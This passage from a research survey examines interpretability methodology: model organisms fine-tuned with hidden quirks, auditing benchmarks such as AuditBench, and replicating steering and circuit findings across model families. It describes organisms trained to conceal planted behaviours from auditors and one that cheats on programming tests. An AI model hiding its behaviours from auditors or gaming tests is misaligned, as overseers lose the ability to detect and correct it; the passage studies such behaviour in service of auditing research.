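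I would trust this comparison most, although it can't rule out a moderate increase. Its task was also easier than the essay's, because a model can mention Paris in a neutral story without contradicting a fact it has learned. Larger models may well be harder to steer toward false facts, but the evidence doesn't support a general decline in steering up to 72 billion parameters. It also provides little direct information about capability, since a recent 70B model can do much more than Llama 2 70B.

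### A procedure for choosing sizes

A sensible approach is to start with the smallest model that passes the competence check, since detailed work on it takes less compute, and then repeat the study's central measurement at two larger sizes from the same family. The repeats help show whether the smallest model is unusual, as Pythia 160M was in having no duplicate-token heads for IOI.

The researcher should fix the test and the pass mark before looking inside any model. The measurement should then be recalibrated at the larger sizes, for example by finding the best layer and strength for steering again instead of reusing the small model's values. Layer positions are easier to compare as fractions of each model's depth. If the effects have the same ordering at all three sizes but their values change, the paper can claim the ordering over that range and should report the values separately for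 each model. If one size disagrees, testing another seed or an intermediate size can help show whether the result changes at a threshold or that training run was just unusual.

For IOI, this is easy with Pythia 160M, 410M and 1.4B. For the "a" or "an" task, the smallest Qwen3 model that passes is already 14B. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the 32B model's behaviour, but had no transcoders for it. In that case, a researcher can repeat a less demanding measurement, such as a probe combined with an intervention, at the larger size and limit the circuit claim to the model where the full analysis was possible.

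## Studying a model fine-tuned to have a known behaviour

Researchers know which behaviour they trained into a model organism, so they can score a method on whether it finds that behaviour. For example, if they trained a model to favour Italian food, they can give a method's output to an investigator who hasn't been told this and count how often the investigator identifies the preference. The investigator is usually another language model, which makes it practical to repeat the test for many methods.

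*Pando* instead scores a method by how well an agent predicts the fine-tuned model's yes-or-no decisions on new inputs, given the method's output and ten of the model's earlier decisions. The rule behind these decisions has to be in the model's parameters, because a method could recover a rule in the prompt from the text alone.

*Pando* concedes that planting a behaviour makes the test less realistic, but argues that failures are still informative, because a method that struggles with a simple planted rule is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. This argument assumes that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones. They often are, because fine-tuning can leave traces that reveal the behaviour, which makes a success weaker evidence that the method would work on a real model. But fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make some methods work worse,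 so failures need to be checked for this too.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The best-known evidence of such traces comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They tested 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one favoured cats after training on sequences of numbers.

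They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two residual streams:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the passage and $j$ is one of its first five token positions. They turned the result into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records which token the model predicts. They also used the result as a steering vector.

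Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens concerned the topic of the fine-tuning, depending on the model organism. When a model trained on false facts about cakes was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking. An agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the activations.

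Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset concerns the same topic, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced the activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models. Predictions of unrelated text improved in two, as one would expect if the models had overfitted. In the third, a Gemma model, predictions of unrelated text got slightly worse, but replacing the components along other directions had a similar effect.

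Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many topics, left few or no traces. A method can therefore score well on a narrowly fine-tuned model by detecting a constant signal about its training topic, without revealing anything about how the behaviour works.

Some real models may have traces similar to those left by narrow fine-tuning. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, advise caution in extrapolating from narrow fine-tuning, but point out that OpenAI's customers can fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them. They add that a tendency to scheme might also show up in contexts unrelated to scheming. An auditor of such models should look for these traces, among other things.

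Minder and colleagues also mixed unrelated data into the training set, keeping 40,000 fine-tuning documents and adding up to 80,000 passages of web text. Adding just 4,000 passages weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

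### Matching the strength of the behaviour

To separate these explanations, researchers need organisms that differ in how they were trained but show the behaviour about equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built a large set of them. The October 2026 version of the study uses three harmless quirks:

- CakeBake models repeat eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F.
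- ItalianFood models favour Italian dishes when food comes up.
- MilitarySubmarine models bring submarines into military topics.

The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. Two used chat transcripts that showed the quirk, one with an equal amount of unrelated data and one without. Two used synthetic documents containing the quirk, with the same two variants. Two more used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. All six started from a finished model. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeated the preference-training stage that OLMo's developers had used, with the quirk in fewer than 2.5% of the pairs. This is closer to how a developer might introduce a quirk by accident.

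The researchers trained 61 organisms. Combining three quirks, seven methods and two base models (OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B) gave 42, repeating CakeBake with two more data orders added 14, and rebuilding MilitarySubmarine from a different data source added five. They also trained 96 "student" models on text written by other models that had a quirk.

They measured strength as how often a model showed the quirk when answering 435 relevant prompts, and adjusted the training until the seven versions roughly matched. In the main comparison, nearly all the models came within six percentage points of the integrated version with the same quirk and base model. The exceptions were the two OLMo CakeBake models trained on documents, which scored 24.4% and 23.4%, compared with 30.6% for the integrated version.

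A difference in a method's scores on two models is hard to interpret unless both models show the trained behaviour about equally often. Suppose a method finds a quirk more often in model A than in model B, but A shows the quirk in 60% of its answers and B in 20%. The difference in scores may be due to how often each model shows the quirk, not how it learned it.

A six-point margin allows a larger relative difference between models when the quirk is rare. The OLMo MilitarySubmarine models mentioned submarines in 75–81% of answers, so six points hardly matters there. The ItalianFood models ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%, compared with 3.0% for the original OLMo model, so training raised the rate almost twice as much in one version (11.5 points) as in another (6.2 points).

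The researchers also checked that the quirk rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, and that an investigator couldn't guess it from ordinary answers to those prompts. The OLMo MilitarySubmarine models trained on documents failed the second check, so the researchers left them out of the main results, along with their Gemma counterparts and the students of both.

### What changed the scores

Szablewski and colleagues tested steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, each with access to the original model for comparison. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator read the oracles' descriptions and guessed the quirk, and judges graded the guess.

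Training method had a large effect. The table below gives the logit lens results for OLMo, as the share of probability that fell on words related to the quirk in the best of three layers:

| Training method | CakeBake | ItalianFood | MilitarySubmarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, quirk data only | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
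| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | 0.1% | Excluded |
| Documents, quirk data only | 2.4% | 0.04% | Excluded |

For MilitarySubmarine, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest, even though the model with the lowest score showed the quirk slightly more often. No training method produced the most readable model for every quirk. A paper that tested the logit lens only on transcript-trained models would report great success with the submarine quirk and almost none with the cake quirk.

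Many of the smallest values are probably noise. To estimate how high a method would score by chance, the researchers applied the judge for one quirk to models that had a different quirk. On unrelated prompts, SAEs scored above this noise level for only one of 12 Gemma organisms. The researchers therefore left SAEs out of the main comparison, although they had tried only one set of features at one layer.

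Integrated DPO usually gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering. The 2.4% logit lens result for ItalianFood is an exception, but it comes from layer 7, where the researchers say logit lens scores for this quirk didn't rise above the noise.

The source of the training data also affected the results. The logit lens and steering generally revealed less when the MilitarySubmarine models were trained on newly generated conversations instead of edited versions of existing ones. The size of the drop varied, and the ranking of training methods changed.

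Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking too. OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for ItalianFood with activation oracles and steering, but quite different ones for CakeBake.

The researchers trained each OLMo CakeBake version on three orderings of the data, and the scores mostly stayed close together. This is only limited evidence that data order has little effect, because most methods hardly detected CakeBake, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The researchers didn't repeat the test with a quirk that the methods found more easily.

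Access to the original model made the largest difference for the logit lens. In the last layer of the MilitarySubmarine model trained only on transcripts, relevant words received 68.7% of the probability when the researchers subtracted the original model's activations, and about 0.001% when they didn't. With activation oracles, the ItalianFood versions' scores differed widely when the original was available but were about the same without it. Methods that depend on this comparison are of little use to an auditor who has no suitable earlier model.

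Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in the students that learned from them, although each student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher. The average was lower in students for every quirk and both base models. The students' average also varied with how the teacher was trained. It was 5.6% for students of DPO models, 21.7% for students of document-trained models and 28.9% for students of transcript-trained models.

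Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training text has an unnatural style that leaves a signature in the activations. Students never see that text, so they may pick up the quirk without the signature. If this is right, part of the 41.1% reflects the training text rather than the quirk. But every student had a different base model from its teacher, so the study can't show what happens when they share one. Students whose teachers got their quirk only from an instruction in the prompt often scored highly, but some also revealed it in ordinary answers.

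The results come from models of about one billion parameters, which are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour, and from quirks that people would notice without an audit. Deception may be represented quite differently from a liking for Italian food. Apart from the CakeBake repeats, each combination of quirk, method and base model generally has one training run. The error bars for activation oracles are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if related judgements were independent. The study gives good evidence that the choice of training method can greatly change a score, but much weaker evidence about which method will give the lowest score on a new quirk.

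### Why mixing gave different results

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data reliably weakened the traces. In the lottery study, mixing clearly lowered activation oracle accuracy in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Logit lens scores showed a moderate tendency to fall with mixing.

Part of the explanation is probably that Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the quirk. In the earlier experiment, adding web text also weakened the planted facts, so there was less to find in the models with fewer traces.

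The two studies also used different methods to read the activations, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) applied a version of Minder and colleagues' measure to 19 of the lottery's OLMo models. In the CakeBake models trained on documents, 22.5% of the tokens the measure produced were relevant without web text mixed into the training data, and 25.2% were relevant with it. Minder and colleagues had studied the same quirk, and both groups had mixed in web text from the same source.

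The amount of training may matter too. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents, while these CakeBake models were trained on at most about 1,000 documents about the quirk. The smaller number may have caused less overfitting, which would have left less for mixing to correct. Minder and colleagues found weaker traces when they used fewer documents, but nobody has varied strength, mixing and amount of training separately.

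About 36% of the chat dataset mixed into the training data for the lottery's transcript and DPO models consisted of duplicates, so those models were trained on less varied data than the researchers intended. The document-trained models used web text and didn't have this problem.

Mixing chat data into the fine-tuning data can also leave traces. Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as a tendency to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. After they mixed in heavily formatted chat data, 11.1% of the models' written reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. This difference makes the organism easier to tell apart from its original model, though it doesn't reveal the bias. Training on mixed data is therefore not enough to show that an organism is realistic.

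### Damage that matching can miss

Two models can show a target behaviour equally often but differ in how well they work otherwise. Wang and colleagues describe two CakeBake models that both showed the behaviour 71% of the time on their test. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other got stuck repeating itself.

They found milder damage in 80 of *Pando*'s organisms, which averaged about 86% of the original model's score on a test of chat quality. Retraining these organisms with DPO on the same rules restored most of the lost quality. They then compared how much each organism had recovered with how much better each of nine tools did at revealing its rule. The two were clearly linked for the logit lens, which tended to improve most on the organisms whose general abilities had improved most. The damage may therefore have caused some of its failures on the original organisms,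 which weakens the argument that failures on simple planted rules set a lower bound.

Their analysis also shows how easily such a link can mislead. Among the original organisms, the more capable ones seemed easier to interpret with nearly every tool, but this was because of the rules planted in them. Some rules were simpler than they looked, which made them easier to guess and also meant that learning them did less damage to the model. Even an agent that had only the ten example decisions and no tool did better on the more capable organisms, though its success couldn't depend on the state of the model. The link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the differences between rules. These differences didn't affect the retraining comparison, because each organism kept the same rule.

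In the 19 lottery models, logit lens scores without access to the original model also rose with general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). I would give this less weight. In Szablewski and colleagues' own measurements of this kind, every score was below 0.1%, so the ranking depends on very small differences. DPO models also did better on both measures, so training method could explain much of the correlation. For the planted medical biases, the direction of the relationship varied. Better chat quality went with fewer relevant tokens for the gender bias, while better medical accuracy went with more for the race bias. General ability is worth reporting, but it can't be used to correct a method's score.

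### What AuditBench varies and leaves unmatched

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and behaviours closer to those that worry safety researchers. The 14 behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained the model to have each behaviour using either transcripts or documents, then used one of two kinds of further training to make it less likely to admit to the behaviour. These combinations gave 56 models. An investigator agent could chat with each model, usually had one extra tool, and ended by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

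The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with weaker training against admitting their behaviour, and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with stronger training against it. On the first group, interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Whether these tools appear to help auditors therefore depends on which models a benchmark includes.

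Sheshadri and colleagues measured how strongly each model showed its behaviour, and all 56 showed it more than the original Llama did. But they didn't match the strength across training methods, so, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, differences between models trained in different ways could come partly from how often the behaviour appears. The document-trained models also admitted to their behaviour more readily, even after the further training, which is another reason the agent may have found them easier.

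This matters less for comparing tools. The researchers tested every tool on the same 56 models, so unequal strength can't explain why one tool did better than another overall. It could still explain why a tool helped on one group of models and not on another. Since the researchers measured the strength of every model, a reanalysis could check whether that difference remains among models of similar strength.

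An agent's success also depends on how well it uses a tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE surfaced features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A low score can mean that the method found nothing or that the agent failed to follow up on what it found. Scoring the tool's output separately helps to tell these apart.

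Planting a behaviour in a model doesn't give researchers a complete list of its quirks. Llama 3.3 70B already had some before fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove them. If an agent correctly reports one of these, the benchmark still counts the answer as wrong.

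## Repeating a result on many models

When matched models exist, a replication should vary one factor at a time. Researchers can vary the seed with PolyPythias, the tokenizer with Meister's collection, and the size with Pythia. If a result fails in one of these comparisons, the factor that varied is probably the reason.

Llama and Qwen differ in almost everything, and no matched set of models exists to isolate which difference affects a result. Researchers can instead test a claim on several families, though a failure will show that the claim was too broad without showing the cause. Rivière and Trott used several seeds of Pythia 14M and repeated their whole study of ambiguous words on Pythia 410M, but they left other families for later, so their finding still comes from models that share one training set and one tokenizer.

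Replicating a result also means rebuilding the tool in each new model. Armstrong and colleagues instead used a learned map to transfer a finished tool between models, which tests something different.

### Retuning by a fixed rule

Settings such as the layer and strength of a steering vector need retuning for each model, since a failure with the original values may only mean that they were wrong there. But if researchers adjust each model by hand until something works, a success means little. They can avoid both problems by fixing the rule for choosing the settings:

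$$\hat\theta_m=\arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta}A(m,\theta;D_{\text{val}}),\qquad \text{result}_m=A(m,\hat\theta_m;D_{\text{test}})$$

Here $\Theta$ is the list of candidate settings, which is the same for every model $m$, and $A$ is the measure of success. The rule is to choose the settings that do best on validation data, then score them on test examples that were not used to choose them.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made steering vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a single behaviour, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. They added Qwen because it differs from Llama in architecture, size and training data. They tested every layer on validation data and chose layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. Because the models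 differ in several ways, this agreement is fairly informative, but a disagreement could have had many causes.

### Deciding what counts as success

Researchers should write down the measure, the pass mark and the size of change that counts as harm before they see any results. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) recorded a predicted accuracy for each of 12 steering tasks in advance. The prediction for steering a model to capitalise a word was at most 5%, but accuracy reached 41–87% in the Llama and Gemma models and only 3–9% in the Mistral ones. Without a recorded prediction, a researcher could easily present either outcome as the expected one.

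If a language model grades the answers, the choice of judge belongs in the plan too. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) had several judges grade the same stored answers. Asking Llama 3 8B Instruct to criticise and revise its answers raised its score by 3.1 percentage points with a Llama judge but lowered it by 3.9 points with GPT-6 Astra.

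### DoLa on ten models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) took three steering methods that earlier papers had shown on a few models and tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It tested one of the methods, DoLa, on only ten models from seven families.

DoLa tries to make a model more truthful by comparing its layers. It uses the logit lens to read next-token probabilities from earlier layers and picks the layer $P$ whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer $L$. It then scores each reasonably likely token $x$ by

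$$\log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

where $q$ is the probability at that layer. The method assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers, so a true answer should gain more probability between $P$ and $L$ than a plausible false one.

The original study reported results only for Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and the news part of FACTOR, where the model must prefer the correct continuation of a passage. The table counts models, treating a change of one percentage point or less as flat.

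| Test | Improved | Flat | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (share of best answers chosen) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| FACTOR | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Llama 1 7B was the only model to improve on both benchmarks, from 26% to 32% on TruthfulQA and from 58% to 63% on FACTOR. Pythia 6.9B gained three points on TruthfulQA and lost three on FACTOR. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of no benefit, because the paper's appendix gives different TruthfulQA baselines for three models. By those figures, Qwen 2 7B gained about two points instead of losing two.

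Repeating the study also exposed a flaw in the original scoring. The original authors had added up DoLa's raw scores over the tokens of each answer without first converting them to probabilities. The raw scores were all positive, so longer answers got higher totals, and the longest answer in TruthfulQA was often the right one. With correct scoring, Llama 1 7B's result on a second TruthfulQA measure, the probability given to true answers, fell from 64% to 52%, still well above the 41% it scored without DoLa.

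Da Silva and colleagues then showed that the flaw could produce a gain by itself. Without comparing any layers, they made all of Llama 2 7B's final-layer scores positive and added a constant to each. The model's accuracy rose from 29% to 34%, although DoLa had barely improved it.

To see why DoLa failed, they tracked the probability of right and wrong answers through the layers. In most models both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so the early layers contained little to compare with the final layer. *PruneCD* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that DoLa often picks the earliest layer available and that the resulting contrast gives little guidance.

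### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model can follow the pattern of opposites and produce "small". If it represents the task of producing opposites as a vector, researchers should be able to insert that vector into a prompt that contains only "big:" and get the same answer.

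To build a function vector, researchers average each attention head's output over many prompts for the task. They then patch these averages, one head at a time, into prompts with uninformative examples, and rank the heads by how far each one restores the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages $\bar a$ for the top $n$ heads, a set written $\mathcal{A}_n$ below. A task vector is simpler because it is the whole residual stream vector at one layer, taken from a prompt with examples. It replaces the corresponding vector in the new prompt.

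$$\text{function vector: } h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\lambda\sum_{\mathcal{A}_n}\bar a\qquad\qquad\text{task vector: } h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{examples}}$$

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, such as forming past tenses, naming capitals and translating single words. They tested function vectors on all 36 models but left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task vector tests because of software changes. They did not sort these results into improved, flat and worse. They compared accuracy with what each model achieved when its prompt contained five examples, and counted the model-task pairs that recovered a given share of it:

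| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

They blame two assumptions. The first, for function vectors, is that a few heads carry the task. In GPT-J, which the original study had examined closely, two of the 448 heads gave nearly the full effect on the capitals task. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the same task needed 128 heads before the vector had any effect, and accuracy kept rising up to 512 heads. The second assumption, shared by both methods, is that some layer will respond to the vector. In some models no layer did, and in others the best layer varied widely between models and tasks.

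They found no architectural feature that separated the models that responded from those that didn't. Fine-tuning for chat or instructions had no consistent effect either, since it tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors.

### Could better tuning rescue the methods?

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain DoLa's failures. Da Silva and colleagues tried four groups of layers and six values of DoLa's other setting, then used the test questions to pick the best result, which favours the method. Sun later tried seven layer settings on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. The best scored 60% on 200 questions, against 61% for ordinary decoding. Sun had to rewrite the method because the official code does not support Llama 3's grouped-query attention, and the rewrite may contain an error. But the two studies agree despite using different test formats.

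Poor tuning explains a large part of the failures of function vectors. With the default settings, 20% of pairs recovered at least 90%, and searching for better settings raised that share to 52%. A replication that used only the defaults would have made the method look much worse than it is.

Even the searched figures are probably too high. The search covered eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model, and kept the highest accuracy on 50 word pairs. An accuracy near 50% on so few word pairs has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of the highest accuracies were partly due to chance. Measuring the chosen combination on separate word pairs would have removed this bias. Even so, about a quarter of the model-task pairs failed to recover half of the five-example accuracy.

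Some of those remaining failures may come from how researchers extract the vectors. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a vector directly to produce the right answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it outperformed both kinds of extracted vector at every layer, and in early layers it matched or exceeded the model's accuracy with examples in the prompt. This is evidence that the model can use a single vector for a task, but much weaker evidence that it forms one when it reads examples, because training can create a vector that the model would not form on its own. Yang and colleagues compare the method with forms of fine-tuning.

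Nadaf offers a partial reply with results from six models in three families. He made steering vectors by contrasting prompts with and without examples, and tuned the layer and strength. Steering passed his threshold in 68 of 72 model-task pairs, but the threshold was only 10% accuracy, and the vectors were not function vectors in the original sense. Accuracy still varied widely between models. The base version of Gemma 2 9B scored 90% at naming a word's broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", while the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.5%.

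Overall, the later work is stronger evidence against the published methods than against the idea that one vector can encode a task. It doesn't overturn the negative results for DoLa.

### How MIB compares methods across models

A replication can also ask whether the best method for one model is the best for another. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, runs circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It scores a circuit $C$ by

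$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference between two answers, $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves exactly like the whole model scores 1.

Any single circuit depends on where the researcher draws the line between important and unimportant links. MIB therefore has each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the links to all of them, and summarises the scores in two areas:

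$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of links kept. A high CPR means the method finds the components that help performance. A low CMD means its circuits behave like the model, including the effects of components that lower the model's performance. If a circuit leaves out heads that lower the right answer's score and reaches $f=1.2$, it raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD. Both areas give little weight to small circuits, since those with at most a tenth of the links cover only a tenth of the range of $k$.

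A second track tests methods that look for a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition, inside an activation. A method's score is how often changing that variable changes the model's answer as predicted.

The rankings agree only in part. Overall, the best circuit-finding methods were attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching, and methods that learn which links to keep. But patching each link exactly, which did best on GPT-2 small, did poorly on Qwen2.5. Information flow routes, a method that follows how much each component contributes to the next, did worse than choosing links at random on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

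Only one task, IOI, allows this comparison across all four models, because GPT-2 small gets 92% of IOI prompts right but at most 9% on any of the benchmark's other tasks. Researchers have also tried out many of these methods on GPT-2 small, and a good ranking there is a poor reason to choose a method for Llama.

A later competition on the same benchmark suggests that combining several methods, or filtering out components with unstable contributions, is more dependable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that both worked well.

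### How much support a number of models gives

Suppose a finding holds in a share $p$ of some population of models. If a researcher draws $n$ models at random and independently, the chance that it holds in all of them is $p^n$. The lowest share that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/n}$$

| Models tested, all positive | Lower bound on the share |
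|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 36 | 92% |

A finding that holds in all three models tested could therefore still fail in most models. One failure in ten models also lowers the lower bound from 74% to about 61%.

These are best cases, because they assume a random sample, which language models don't offer, and a correct verdict from every test.

### Why related models count for less

The calculation treats every model as new evidence, but models from one family share data, tokenizer and design. If a finding holds in Llama 3.1 8B, it will probably hold in the instruction-tuned version too, so the second success adds little evidence. Counting the 14 families in *Steering off Course* instead of its 36 models would lower the bound for a perfect record from 92% to 81%.

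Even 14 is too high a count, because it treats Llama 1, 2, 3.1 and 3.2 as separate families. *LLM DNA* (2025), which compares models by how they behave, recovered the lineage from Llama 2 to Llama 3 without using release dates. The models in *Steering off Course* come from only eight developers, and a result that held for all eight would give a lower bound of 69% on the success rate.

Related models can have different names and developers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. It also compared the weights of 21 public models that share Llama 7B's architecture and sorted them into six groups, each descended from one model trained from scratch. If a result held in every model tested, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of models where it holds would be 87% for 21 independent models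 but 61% for six.

Models trained separately may still resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to choose the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how closely models with undisclosed weights are related, using their replies to ordinary chat prompts. Its ranking of model pairs differs from that of PhyloLM, an earlier method that also uses outputs, so there is no settled measure yet.

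A rough correction lies between counting models and counting families. If $n$ models fall into families of equal size $g$, and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of models is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho}$$

For 36 models in 14 families, $g$ is about 2.6. A correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ gives roughly 20 effective models and a bound of 86%. But $\rho$ is hard to choose. If every model passes, the results can't be used to estimate how strongly related models agree, and the studies of errors and weights measure something else. Reporting the family count first is therefore safer.

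When results are numbers and some of them differ, a hierarchical model can estimate the dependence. Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes models that give each language one component shared with its family and one of its own. Applied to language models, the result for model $i$ in family $j$ would be

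$$y_{ij}=\mu+f_j+u_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $f_j$ the family's departure from it and $u_{ij}$ the model's own. If the $f_j$ vary a lot and the $u_{ij}$ hardly at all, the next model to test should come from a new family.

### Reporting a partial replication

Most replications succeed in some models and fail in others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) coded published findings as replicated, partially replicated, failed or without evidence. Keeping "no evidence" apart from "failed" is important, but the word "partial" leaves out where the finding held. Suppose, in an invented example, that a researcher looks for a circuit in 12 models:

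| Family | Found | Not found | Model can't do the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit was present in 7 of the 10 models that could do the task. "Replicated in 70% of models" would be accurate but misleading, because all three failures are in family C. It is more useful to report that the circuit appeared in two of the three testable families, and that something about C, not yet identified, may prevent it. Family D provides no evidence either way, but leaving its model out of the table would hide that the researcher tried it.

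The report should also say which part of the claim held, using properties such as function and position. In Nadaf's experiments, steering often worked in all three families, but the internal change that came with it did not replicate across them. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering it to name an object's colour raised the share of right answers readable with the logit lens in the middle of the network from 1% to 92%. On comparable tasks in Llama and Gemma, steering left the readings almost unchanged.

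## Applying results to production models

Nearly all the studies described so far used models that anyone can download. Their results may not carry over to production models, which differ from research models in several ways.

| Difference | Why it could change a result | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Large models can have mechanisms that small ones lack | Open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and Chinchilla 70B |
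| Post-training | It changes how a model uses what it learned earlier | Base and instruction-tuned versions of several open-weight models |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Changing an activation can change which experts later layers use | A few open-weight models, such as OLMoE |
| Long reasoning | The model spreads its computation over many written tokens | A few pairs of otherwise similar open-weight models |
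| Closed weights | Outsiders can't read or change the activations | Only the developers' own studies |

Closed weights don't affect how a model computes anything, but they determine who can check the other four.

There is little evidence on long reasoning, and it is not encouraging. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 test items on cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates. They compared models that share an architecture, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the version that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. A steering vector that controlled the bias in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to the reasoning model with the same architecture. They added the vector at one fixed strength, so adjusting the strength might recover some of the effect.

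Developers also deploy production models as agents, which can change the effect of an interpretability tool even when the model stays the same. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) tested the same steering vector on the same model in ordinary chat and in an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. In most of its five test cases, which came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 families, the main change was how strong the vector had to be. A strength chosen in chat could therefore be wrong for an agent.

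### Methods, findings and tools

"Transfer" can mean three things. A method, such as circuit tracing, transfers if it gives reliable results on a new model, even if they differ from the original model's. A finding, such as "attention heads copy the name that occurs once", transfers if it is true of the new model. A tool that researchers have already fitted, such as a probe or a steering vector, transfers if it still works on the new model's activations.

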